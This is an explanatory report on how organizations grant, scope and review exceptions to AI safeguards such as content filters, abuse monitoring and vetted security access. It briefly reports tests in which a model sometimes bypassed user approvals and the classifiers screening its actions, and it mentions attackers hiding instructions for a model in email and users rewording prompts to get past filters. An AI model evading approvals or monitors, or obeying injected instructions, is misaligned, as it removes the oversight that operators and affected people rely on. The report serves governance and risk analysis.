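# Exceptions to AI safeguards: how organizations approve, limit and review them

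## What it means to grant an exception and accept a risk

An exception to an AI safeguard is a recorded permission to depart from that safeguard within a stated scope. A safeguard is any measure that makes an AI system's misuse or failure less likely or less harmful, such as a content filter, monitoring, a required test or human review. The baseline is the set of safeguards that apply without an exception. AI developers grant exceptions to customers and sometimes to their own releases, and banks and government agencies grant them to projects that cannot yet meet a rule, or cannot meet it at all. Granting an exception is also a decision about risk, because the safeguard was presumably put in place to reduce it.

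In May 2026, AppSec Santa (2026), a one-person security research practice, wanted to analyze a worm, a self-spreading malicious program, that had hijacked a release of the Bitwarden password manager's command-line tool. The worm searched its victims' machines for login tokens belonging to AI coding assistants. The researcher asked one of those assistants, Claude Code from the AI developer Anthropic, to explain how the theft worked. A filter blocked the request and displayed a link to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can ask the company to relax that filter. The researcher applied at noon, and Anthropic approved the application by 3:27 p.m. Claude Code then gave a full technical answer to the same question.

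The filter is the safeguard here, its normal setting is the baseline, and the approval is the exception. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a letter to a different applicant that September, shows the scope of such an approval most clearly. Anthropic relaxed its filter for the uses the applicant had described, on one organization's account only, and continued to block ransomware development and mass data theft.

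Relaxing the filter adds risk, because the applicant may have lied or a thief may get hold of the account. Anthropic offsets part of this risk with compensating controls, which are measures that stand in for the relaxed safeguard. It monitors approved accounts, and under the current rules, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, it also checks identities and requires approved organizations to replace long-lived access keys frequently. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the measures actually in place. Someone with authority has to decide to go ahead despite it, which is called risk acceptance, and a named person, the risk owner, has to answer for the consequences.

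Anthropic's Safeguards Team signed the September letter without naming an individual, so an outsider cannot tell which person owns the risk. The letter has a reference number, which suggests an entry in some kind of exception register, a central list of all exceptions with the scope, reason, owner, approver and end date of each. The letter has no end date. When an exception has one, continuing past that date requires a new decision, called a renewal.

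Some safeguards apply before anyone uses the system. Banks require model validation, an independent check that a model works as intended and that its limits are known. A bank that lets a team use a model before that check has also granted an exception. Terms for exceptions vary between fields, though many official rules use the word "waiver". In the 2015 edition of its quality-management terms, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) separates a deviation permit from a concession, and the EU's railway agency (ERA) reproduces both definitions. A deviation permit allows a departure from requirements before the product exists (ERA, *Deviation permit*). A concession allows the use or release of a product that already fails them (ERA, *Concession*). The UK Ministry of Defence dropped such distinctions in one of its standards and combined deviations, production permits and waivers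 into a single concession process. The timing still matters for AI, because a developer that releases a model after a failed test knows what the test found, while one that skips the test does not.

### Acceptance and the other responses to a risk

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists four responses to a risk: avoid, mitigate, transfer and accept. Anthropic could have refused every applicant to avoid the risk of misused approvals, but that would also have prevented the defensive work those applicants do. It mitigated, or reduced, the risk by monitoring accounts and keeping the worst uses blocked.

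Transfer means sharing the consequences with somebody else, usually an insurer. The AI developer OpenAI, which runs a similar program, does it by contract. If somebody uses a customer's approved access in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. This shifts the financial loss but does not help a hospital whose files an attacker has encrypted, and Quinn and colleagues point out that lost customer trust does not transfer either. An organization that goes ahead accepts whatever risk remains after the other responses.

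ISO defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk", in a vocabulary that India adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022). A note to the definition requires accepted risks to be monitored and reviewed. One definition in NIST's glossary entry *risk response* similarly uses the phrase "intentional and informed decision". Unlike ISO, Quinn and colleagues reserve acceptance for risks within the organization's tolerance, the level of risk it is prepared to bear.

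For frontier AI, requiring an accepted risk to fall within the developer's risk tolerance may not rule anything out. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) wrote that no AI developer had explicitly set the kind of tolerance they recommend, such as a maximum yearly probability of a defined disaster. Developers set it implicitly through the mitigations they chose. If that is right, any risk a developer accepts falls within its tolerance, because accepting the risk sets the tolerance. Campos and colleagues would rather have regulators set the level, as they do in aviation, where the US standard is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They reason that the tolerance should reflect how much risk society will accept, and that most people harmed by a misused model are not the developer's shareholders or customers.

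Granting an exception also differs from ordinary risk acceptance, in which an organization decides to live with a risk it already has, because it brings back a risk the organization had worked to reduce. ISO's list of ways to treat a risk includes this option, described as "taking or increasing risk in order to pursue an opportunity". The request therefore needs to show a benefit to weigh against the risk, as well as that the organization can tolerate it.

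Accepting a risk differs from neglecting it because someone weighs the risk, records the decision and is responsible for it. Quinn and colleagues include a sample risk register with an invented entry about a PC that could be stolen from a reception area. The likelihood is 0.75 and the impact 0.1, which multiply to an exposure of 7.5%, rated low. The response is "accept", the cost is $0, the owner is Kira Caldwell, and the status is open. A company with the same PC in a similar lobby but no register entry has the same exposure, but it has neglected the risk, even if its managers felt comfortable with it. Nobody there compared the likely loss with the price of a cable lock, nobody will reconsider the risk when the PC starts to hold customer records, and there will be nobody to ask about it after a theft.

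ISO defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk", so a manager who is accountable for a relaxed filter but has no authority to restore it does not own the risk. ISO allows the owner to be an entity, but Campos and colleagues want it to be a person. That seems better for exceptions, because a committee can approve something without any of its members feeling responsible for it.

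### What does not count as an exception

A defect awaiting repair also leaves a system short of the baseline, but the organization intends to fix it. US agencies track such defects in a plan of actions and milestones, which lists tasks, resources and scheduled completion dates. Under CMMC, the US Defense Department's security certification for contractors, the difference between a temporary deficiency and an enduring exception depends on whether a fix is feasible, according to two security consultancies. GuidePoint Security's *Understanding CMMC* describes a temporary deficiency as one with a known fix and a documented path to it. Coalfire Federal's *CFR 32 Digest* (2024) says enduring exceptions cover equipment that cannot feasibly be made fully compliant, such as medical devices.

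Anthropic separates repairs from exceptions too. When the filter still blocks an approved user's legitimate work, the company asks for a report of the suspected false positive so that its staff can correct the filter. The distinction is less clear until the repair is made, because somebody has to accept the risk of running a defective system. If the repair is repeatedly postponed, the delay becomes an exception that nobody granted.

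The AppSec Santa researcher could have reworded the question until it got past the filter, but made a point of not doing so. Rewording it would have been an unauthorized bypass, even if it produced the same answer, because nobody at Anthropic would have weighed the risk or set conditions, and Anthropic would have had no permission to withdraw. An organization with a valid exception can also end up bypassing the safeguard, for example by serving its own customers through the relaxed filter without separate approval, which violates Anthropic's terms.

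Reclassification removes the need for an exception by moving a system or use into a category that the safeguard does not cover. Sometimes this corrects an honest mistake, but it can also drop a safeguard with little notice, because it produces no request, owner or end date. In security work, the same task might or might not need permission, depending on how it is labeled. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic counted malware reverse engineering and incident response as benign when it described the filter on its Fable 5 model. Anthropic's program rules of October 2026, however, list malware analysis and incident response among the uses that approval covers on other models.

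A change to the rule applies to everyone. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced its single level of relaxed access with three tiers, each with its own entry requirements. This changed the program for all applicants and has no expiry date. Anthropic still decides whether to admit each applicant to a tier and can reverse that decision, so each approval is still an exception, though a more predictable one than before. An organization that keeps granting the same exception to everyone who asks should probably change the rule and defend the new one openly.

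### From request to closure

To request an exception, an applicant explains which safeguard is in the way, for what work, and how long the exception should last. Someone then assesses whether the need is real, how much risk the change would add, and whether a smaller change would be enough. A person with the authority to accept that risk makes the decision, which does not have to be a simple yes or no. For example, when applicants ask Anthropic for a higher tier but so far qualify only for a lower one, it gives them the lower tier while it reviews the rest of the application.

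Approval comes with conditions, such as a list of permitted users, a ban on passing the access to outsiders, or compensating controls. Monitoring lasts as long as the exception does. Monitors need to check whether the holder is staying within scope and whether the facts behind the decision are still true. OpenAI relies on customers for part of the second check, requiring them to report any material change to the information in their application.

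The exception expires on its end date and the safeguard applies again, unless somebody renews the permission after a new assessment. It can end sooner if the work is finished or the approver withdraws permission. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had a written policy covering all of this for its computer systems when its inspector general (TIGTA) audited it in *The Internal Revenue Service Does Not Adequately Manage Information Technology Security Risk-Based* (2014). The policy allowed an exception only if meeting the requirement was technically or operationally impossible, or was not cost-effective. Only an authorizing official, a senior manager with formal responsibility for the system, could accept the risk. The permission lapsed after a year, and staff were supposed to renew it or address the weakness before then. Every decision was supposed to be kept in a central library.

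Anthropic's September letter lacks that last stage. The company reserves the right to revoke or narrow the approval if activity falls outside the approved uses, but revocation depends on somebody noticing a problem, so an approval that causes no visible trouble can stay in force.

### Why allow exceptions at all

People write rules with typical cases in mind, and software applies a filter's rules literally. The AppSec Santa researcher's question about stolen tokens would have looked the same whether it came from someone building a detector or someone building the next worm. SecurityBrief UK reported that Anthropic has acknowledged that many of the actions it blocks are routine in professional security testing. Without exceptions, a provider has to either loosen the filter and let criminals through or keep it strict and block professionals. Exceptions let it exempt the professionals and keep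 the filter strict for everyone else. This protects the baseline, because people soon loosen a rule that constantly blocks good work.

The other argument for allowing exceptions is that some people will secretly switch a safeguard off if they cannot ask for one. An engineer who cannot meet a deadline with the safeguard on, and has no permitted way around it, can either miss the deadline or switch it off and tell no one. If the engineer switches it off, the organization carries a risk that is unrecorded and that nobody is responsible for, and it does not know that its rule has a problem. When engineers can request an exception, the organization at least learns about the risk and the problem with the rule.

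This argument rests more on reasoning than on measurement, and it applies best to staff who control the settings themselves. Customers who cannot reach the provider's filter have fewer ways to evade it, though they may be able to reword a request or move to another company's model. People are probably less likely to evade a safeguard if a form gets them an answer the same afternoon than if they must wait three months for a committee. But an approval granted in under four hours may have involved little checking.

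However, there is a worry that making exceptions easy to get weakens the rule. The person asking has a concrete need today, while the added risk is small and uncertain and usually falls on someone who isn't involved in the decision, so approving the request is always the more comfortable choice. But small risks add up. If each of 100 exceptions carries an independent 1% chance of a serious incident in a year, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, even though no approver ever had to decide whether to accept a risk that large.

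IRS policy permits exceptions for only two reasons, but auditors from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found nobody at the agency checking that exceptions were based on either one. On one platform, the authorizing official had accepted 27 missing or weak security controls. The accepted gaps included a lack of secure communications and an inability to detect unauthorized changes to software. The auditors asked for the analysis behind those decisions and received none. TIGTA warned that an agency that decides outside its own guidelines may be accepting too much risk.

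## Which AI safeguards are relaxed, and for whom

Most of the AI exceptions that outsiders can study are those that providers grant to customers, because providers have to tell applicants the terms. In 2026, cloud customers could ask to turn off content filters or opt out of monitoring. Security and biology professionals could apply for a less restricted model, and some government agencies had their own usage rules. Employers also decided whether staff could let coding agents act without asking. Developers' decisions to release a model and US agencies' waivers for their own systems follow different procedures. The IRS, for example, exempted its own systems from its own rules. Providers describe in detail how to get an exception but publish much less about how one ends.

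### Content filters and abuse monitoring on Azure

Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, sells access to AI models, including OpenAI's. Its content filters, which Microsoft now calls guardrails, rate material by severity and block what exceeds a threshold. For abuse monitoring, Microsoft software and staff also analyze prompts and answers for harmful content and patterns that suggest a breach of Microsoft's terms.

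Microsoft lets every customer change the thresholds of its content filter, so changing them does not require an exception. Customers need approval to turn the filter partly or fully off or to modify abuse monitoring, with a separate form for each. Only customers and partners with a Microsoft account team, or in an eligible program, can apply. Microsoft mentions additional requirements but specifies only that some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning off monitoring.

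The only published criterion is that the customer has a Microsoft account team, which does not show how risky the customer's work is. A small charity that sorts messages about self-harm has a good reason to want the filter off but cannot apply if it has no account team, while a large company that has one can apply with a weak reason. Microsoft may judge that account teams know their customers well enough to notice a bad request, and its unpublished requirements may cover the intended use, but outsiders cannot check either.

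In 2024, only approved business customers could use OpenAI's models on Azure, and they had to register and attest to every intended use, according to Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*. Microsoft has since dropped registration for most models for all customers. It now examines customers mainly through the forms they submit to request modified filtering or monitoring.

The monitoring exemption exists mostly for confidentiality. Microsoft says some customers handle highly sensitive data or have no right to let Microsoft store their prompts and have people read them. A law firm with client files could be in either position. According to Microsoft Tech Community, the company's forum, Microsoft stores no prompts or answers for an exempt customer's subscription, so its staff have nothing to review. Automated checks may still run while the model handles each request, but they keep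 no data afterwards.

Microsoft warns that it may detect abuse less accurately without human review. Lower accuracy matters more for an exception than for an ordinary setting, because the approver relies on monitoring to learn whether granting it was a mistake, and an exemption from monitoring removes much of that evidence. If a customer holds both approvals, no filter blocks a harmful answer and a reviewer won't find it later.

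If Microsoft confirms abuse, it usually gives the customer a chance to explain or fix the problem, but it can suspend or end access when the abuse is severe or recurring. Microsoft publishes no end date or renewal process for either approval.

Anthropic has a similar exemption with a clearer ending. By default, data from its most capable public model, Claude Fable 5.2, is retained for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Eligible customers can use the model with no retention until a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is available. Customers will then store the data in their own cloud infrastructure, where automated monitoring will run on it, and their own staff will do any human review by default. This is better than no ending, because Anthropic has named the safeguard that will take over, but the exemption has no fixed end date and will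 last longer if the replacement is delayed.

Customers can also combine the retention exemption with other exceptions. Those who have it for Fable or Mythos models can join the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the security filter, and have no data retained on any of the program's models, as long as the work is internal. Anthropic currently offers the program on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service only to organizations that already have the retention exemption, because the program normally requires human review of automated safety flags and Bedrock does not support that yet. Someone who assessed the looser filter and the missing data separately could easily underestimate the risk of having both.

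### Vetted access for security and biology work

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while users have to apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. When Fable's safeguards flag a question, a weaker model often answers it instead. In most of Anthropic's applications, Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged cybersecurity questions and Claude Opus 5 answers flagged biology questions. Users approved for Mythos therefore get the stronger model's help on subjects where other people get an older model's.

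OpenAI's Daybreak program, formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber, has two tiers, Blue and Red. Anthropic's program has three: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Much of the work these programs cover is penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A red team is a group that does this regularly.

| Tier | Who may apply | Typical work | Limit on users | Target time for a decision |
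|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organizations | Penetration testing, writing attack code | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organizations | Testing power grids, flight systems, bank transfer systems | 25 | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Organizations, governments and individuals | Malware analysis, checking patches | Not published | Not published |
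| Daybreak Red | Organizations | Advanced security assessments | Not published | Not published |

Anthropic asks for more evidence at each higher tier. An individual applying for Defense Access needs government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own red team has to document the company's security program, name the team's leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, and can show a recent contract, report or client reference. For Specialized Access, which Anthropic reviews together with the US government, applicants must detail what they cannot do with Red Team Access. A similar requirement would be useful for any exception, because it makes applicants show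 that a smaller one would not be enough.

The conditions vary in how easily Anthropic can enforce them. Applicants for the higher tiers attest that they run background checks and control the devices their testers use, and Anthropic has to trust them or investigate. Software enforces other conditions. A group of users in Anthropic's developer console cannot use Red Team Access until an administrator turns off API keys, the codes that let programs connect to the model. If an organization exceeds its limit of 75 users, all of its groups automatically lose access until it is back within the limit.

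OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It tells customers that a contract or purchase does not guarantee access. Individuals must be at least 18 and have a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. They can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI acknowledges that some individuals have Red "as an exception".

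Daybreak's approval takes effect only after an administrator enables it for particular users or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding application, each user must also turn on a switch that is off by default. An approved engineer who mostly writes ordinary code can keep the normal safeguards on and relax them only for malware analysis. This seems a simple way to reduce the added risk, though it does little against an attacker who has taken over the account and can find the switch.

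OpenAI also ties approvals to particular models. Blue relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol, which requires Red. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a specialized security model of the same name, and even organizations that already have Red need a separate approval to use it. Anthropic's tiers instead cover its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models from a stated version onward, so an approval appears to extend to their successors. This saves applicants from reapplying every few months, but someone who accepted the risk of one model in October may also have accepted the risk of a more capable one in November without assessing it.

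Approved users can face far fewer restrictions than ordinary users. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reported an internal OpenAI test of advanced security requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available to Red organizations, completed 95% of them, while the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. Because so few of these requests are blocked for approved users, protection depends mostly on vetting those users and monitoring them afterwards. Some limits remain at every level. Anthropic, for example, prohibits denial-of-service attacks, extortion and election interference in all three of its tiers.

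Biology programs publish less. Fable still sends questions about life sciences research and development to Opus models. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, that gives professionals access to Mythos for such work. In September 2026, the program had only its first participants, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations. By November, Anthropic was inviting biomedical research organizations to apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

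OpenAI's equivalent is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company considers an institution's biosafety and security controls along with the intended use. Approved researchers get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, which could help develop either medicines or weapons. OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weaponization and monitors for abuse. Institutions have to ask their account representative for the application, so the detailed questions and any end date are not public.

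### How vetted access ends

Neither cybersecurity program has a published expiry date or renewal schedule for approvals. Anthropic can withdraw access for policy violations, but it does not say publicly how often it reviews approvals when no problems have arisen, or whether a customer can appeal a withdrawal.

OpenAI publishes more about how individuals lose access. According to OpenAI, a person can lose approval by turning off the required account security or no longer having a qualifying security key. Existing individual users had until October 1, 2026 to meet these requirements. Anyone who loses approval this way must fix the problem, verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of approval. These rules cover account security but not whether the person still does the work that justified the approval, so a researcher who moves from malware analysis to marketing could keep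 access along with the security key and subscription.

OpenAI also withdrew access from some Blue accounts after it found a technical error in its verification process. It apologized and told the affected users to apply again under the current requirements. This inconvenienced users who had done nothing wrong, but it shows that a provider can make existing users justify their access again. Regular renewal would use the same process but give users more notice.

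OpenAI does give one date, February 1, 2027, when it will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its developer service. The removal retires an old model without ending customers' approval, and OpenAI tells them to move to the most capable security model available to them.

Some people stop needing an exception because the provider loosens the rule for everyone. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to let all users look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. It estimated that Claude Code users would see about 60% fewer interventions from the security filter per session. Its updated biology filter reacted 85% less often to harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 then blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says the model's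 safeguards are as strong as before. After such a change, the people who still apply for exceptions probably want riskier help on average, so the old approval rate may no longer be appropriate.

### Usage policies for governments

Other exceptions change what a customer may do under its contract, whether or not any filter changes. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits many uses, including weapons design, battlefield management, and tracking people without their consent. The policy allows Anthropic to agree on different restrictions with certain government customers to suit their public mission and legal powers, but only if Anthropic judges that the contract's restrictions and the remaining safeguards adequately mitigate the potential harm.

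Anthropic described its first such exceptions in 2024. They allowed selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as combating human trafficking or identifying covert influence campaigns. There is no public application process. Anthropic chooses the customers and judges the risk. Because it publishes the general clause but not the contracts, outsiders cannot see when an exception ends or what would lead Anthropic to revoke it.

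In 2026 a dispute over these terms went to court. In July 2025 Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the court's opinion. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on February 26.

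Anthropic objected to those two uses, not to military work in general. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that he believed deeply in using AI to defend the United States and other democracies. He noted that the department already used Claude extensively for intelligence analysis and other critical work. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, without additional limits from a supplier. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

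Anthropic challenged the government's action in two courts because the department had relied on two legal designations. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company argued that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk that the law covers. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

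The ruling decided whether the department could exclude a supplier, not which contract term was wiser. One argument for the department's term is that laws and elected officials should limit what a military does, and that a private company should not have a veto. The arguments against it are that a law may have been written before it was practical to search millions of people's messages, and that a developer may know better than its customer where its model is unreliable. Both sides have some force, and they make different parties responsible for the risk. Under Anthropic's terms, the company decides which uses to permit and answers for that decision. An "any lawful use" term would permit every legal use in advance, so the company would have no individual exceptions to assess and no contractual basis for withdrawing permission from a legal use that turned out badly.

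### Coding agents that act without asking

Coding agents edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Many can ask the user for approval before acting, which is a form of human review. Users find these requests tiresome, so products often include a mode in which the agent acts without asking. On workplace accounts, an administrator may be able to control who can use that mode. The code editor Cursor, for example, has a settings page for each group of employees. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* mentions automatic-run controls on that page, next to the section where a company applies to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for the same group.

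These two exceptions appear on one page but have different approvers. Anthropic decides whether to relax its security filter, and the applicant agrees to Anthropic's terms, not Cursor's. The employer decides whether an agent may act without asking. It doesn't have to send a request to anyone outside the company, so it chooses what to check, what conditions to set and when the permission ends. The setting records only what the agents may do. Unless the employer also enters the decision in its exception register, people soon forget the reason for it and who owns the risk.

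Asking for permission is an imperfect safeguard even when it is on, because people who see the same question many times a day tend to stop reading it. In tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also found that the model could still sometimes bypass approvals, as well as the automated classifiers that screen actions in its automatic mode. An employer that lets agents run unattended therefore needs a compensating control that works even if the agent ignores its instructions. It could run the agent on an isolated machine with no passwords to live systems and no access to customer data.

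### A person, a use or a whole product

An exception can apply to a person, to a use, or to everything that passes through a product or account. Anthropic's individual Defense Access covers only the person who applied. Its approval for a managed service covers a use, in which staff at the company running the service do security work with Claude for a customer. The customer receives the reviewed results and never prompts the model. Microsoft's monitoring exemption covers all OpenAI model use in a subscription, regardless of user or purpose.

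An exception is riskier when only a few people need it but it applies to their whole organization. Suppose a company with 120 employees on Anthropic's Team plan applies for Defense Access because three of its engineers analyze malware. Anthropic cannot limit the access to some users on that plan, so approval relaxes the filter for all 120. A thief could then get around the filter by stealing any of 120 accounts instead of one of three. On the Enterprise plan, the company could give the access to a role that only the three engineers hold.

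The number of people covered by an exception can also grow after approval. An administrator with Defense Access on an Enterprise plan can add people without a new application, with no default limit on how many. Red Team Access is stricter, because the administrator can add only members of the team named in the application. The Defense Access rule suits a growing security department, but after two years the users may be very different from the group that Anthropic assessed.

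Software can widen an exception's scope even faster than new staff can. If a developer connects a customer-facing chatbot to an account with relaxed safeguards, every customer uses the developer's exception, including those the provider would have rejected. This can happen unintentionally, because programs often run in an account's default workspace when no one has chosen another. It therefore helps that Anthropic does not let administrators assign the Cyber Verification Program to the default workspace. OpenAI also excludes default projects from Daybreak.

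Both companies also restrict deliberate use in products. OpenAI does not allow Daybreak access in customer-facing products and directs customers who want this to a separate partner program. Anthropic requires a new approval for each service or product, which must name the company officer who signs off. It accepts applications for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model.

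An exception for a product can be safer than one for a person if the product allows only a narrow task. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that it had put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for people to review. This lets more people benefit from the model, with fewer opportunities for misuse than in an open conversation.

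Customers can sometimes narrow an exception that the provider cannot. A hospital that needs Azure's monitoring exemption for one project with patient records could put that project in a separate subscription and request the exemption only for that subscription. The hospital's public chatbot and staff writing assistant would then stay under normal monitoring.

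## What a request must contain and how to estimate the added risk

AI providers publish who may apply for an exception but say little about how they estimate the risk it adds. People in computer security have worked on this problem for longer, and Indiana's state government has a usable model. The Indiana Office of Technology's *Exceptions Management Policy* lists what a state agency must write down when it requests an exception to one of the state's computer rules. The policy has no fields specific to AI, but most of the information it requires would also suit a request for an exception to an AI safeguard.

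### What each field prevents

An agency has to name the policy and the exact provision or sentence it cannot follow. Otherwise, the exception can easily become broader than the agency needs. A team that asks for relief from "the monitoring policy" may only want to stop storing prompts, but an approval in those words would also let it drop automated checks and human review. Exact references also show when many teams have trouble following the same sentence.

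The business justification must include precise details, so "operational needs" is not enough. IOT does not list acceptable reasons, but the Kansas Information Technology Executive Council's *Information Security Exception Policy* (2025) does. It allows an exception if the agency will soon retire the system, if a technical, business or legal limit prevents compliance, or if the agency has another solution that protects at least as well.

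The payment card industry does not accept every reason for an exception. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) lets a company use a compensating control only if it has a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint. O'Connor and Bloomfield, in *All About INFI*, a presentation for the council, add that neither convenience for the sake of pleasing customers nor poor planning counts as a constraint. By that standard, scheduling a launch too early would not justify skipping a required test of an AI system.

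Indiana's agencies must also identify the risks, so the requester has to describe what could go wrong before anyone approves the request. A vague entry such as "possible misuse" is almost useless to an approver. An entry such as "a user could get working instructions for poisoning someone" is specific enough for the approver to estimate the risk and for a monitoring team to know what to look for.

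The request must next list the compensating controls, "planned or implemented", that will reduce the additional risk to a tolerable level. This prevents a team from removing a safeguard without offering a substitute. Accepting controls that are only planned is a weakness, though, because the exception could start months before the substitute does. An AI request should give the date the substitute will start working, and the exception should not begin before then.

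The last field is a repair plan with a target date. The agency must say whether it can finish the repair with the resources it has, and what else it would need. This helps the approver judge whether the date is realistic. If the plan needs two engineers and the team has none to spare, for example, the approver can see that the date is unrealistic. IOT limits each request to six months, so an agency that misses the date has to explain its progress in a new request.

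Some AI exceptions involve nothing that needs repair. For example, a penetration tester will need a looser security filter for as long as the job lasts. In such cases, the plan can list what would end the need, such as the tester leaving the job or the provider releasing a filter that blocks fewer legitimate requests.

### What an AI request should add

A request for an exception to an AI safeguard should name the model version, so that the approval does not carry over to a more capable successor. The compensating control also needs retesting with each new version, because a monitor that detected the old model's harmful answers may miss the new model's.

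A request should also define the user group, with a maximum size and a rule for who may join. People outside that group can sometimes give the system instructions too. For example, a system that reads incoming email takes in text from anyone who can send one, including attackers who hide instructions for the model in a message. A request for such a system that lists only "our twelve analysts" leaves out other people who can influence it.

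The tools the system can use determine how far a mistake can spread. If the system only writes text, a person still has to act on a harmful answer. If it can send email, run code or make payments, it may do harm before anyone reads the answer. The request should list each tool and what the system may do with it, since permission to read a customer database is much less dangerous than permission to change it.

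Finally, the request should list events that void the approval, such as a new model version, an added tool, a larger user group or a monitor that stops working. IOT requires a new request if the original conditions have "substantially changed", but does not define what counts as substantial. The holder of an exception has an incentive to consider a change minor, so agreeing on the events in advance is safer. Software can detect most of these events and turn the safeguard back on.

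### An invented example

Suppose an insurer runs a public claims assistant that receives 1,000,000 requests a month. Its violence filter keeps blocking customers who describe their injuries, so the product team asks to switch the filter off while engineers retrain it. The example and its numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Provision | Rule 4.2 of the insurer's AI standard: "The violence filter runs on every request" |
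| Justification | The filter wrongly blocks 3,000 injury descriptions a month, and those customers have to phone instead |
| Added risk | Users could get advice on injuring someone |
| Compensating control | A new monitor holds suspicious answers until a person has checked them |
| Repair plan | Retrain the filter by June 30, with one engineer already on the team and $40,000 for labeled examples |
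| Model version | The version now in use, and no other |
| User group | Customers with an open claim |
| Tools | Can read the customer's own claim, cannot send email or make payments |
| Events that void approval | New model version, new tool, monitor offline for an hour, or monitor stopping fewer than half of the test requests |

Of the million requests, 100 are harmful. The filter stops 95 of them, so 5 pass. These 5 are the baseline, and the added risk of an exception is the number of harmful requests it lets through beyond them.

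| Arrangement | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests that pass | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on | 95 | 5 | 1 time |
| Filter off, no monitor | 0 | 100 | 20 times |
| Filter off, monitor stops 60 | 60 | 40 | 8 times |
| Filter off, monitor stops 30 | 30 | 70 | 14 times |

If a control stops a share c of H harmful requests, H × (1 − c) pass. The insurer's monitor would have to stop 95%, as the filter did, to bring the risk back to the baseline. The multiple is large because the filter stopped most harmful requests. If it had stopped only half, switching it off would have doubled the number that pass.

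The same result can sound reassuring or alarming, depending on how it is described. A product team could truthfully write that the monitor stops most harmful requests, or that the harmful requests that get through rise only from 0.0005% to 0.004% of all traffic. A critic could truthfully write that eight times as many harmful requests get through. An exception request should therefore give the number of harmful requests that get through before and after the exception, which here are 5 and 40.

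This monitor would probably not qualify under payment card rules. They require a compensating control to provide a similar level of defense to the original requirement, according to the text reproduced by WithPCI, and stopping 60 harmful requests is not similar to stopping 95. An AI company may set a less strict rule and weigh the benefit. The insurer would spare 3,000 customers a phone call, but 35 more harmful requests would get through, or one for about every 86 customers helped. That might be acceptable if the 35 are crude insults, but not if they are workable plans for hurting somebody.

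### Why the catch rate must come from this traffic

The 60% figure for the monitor may come from a vendor's test on ordinary conversations. The insurer's customers routinely write about broken bones and car crashes, which makes a harmful question harder to spot. If the monitor stops only 30 of the 100, then 70 pass, fourteen times the baseline, and the approver has accepted nearly twice the risk described in the request. The PCI Security Standards Council warns that a compensating control's effectiveness depends on its environment, the surrounding controls and its configuration, so a control that works in one place may not work in another.

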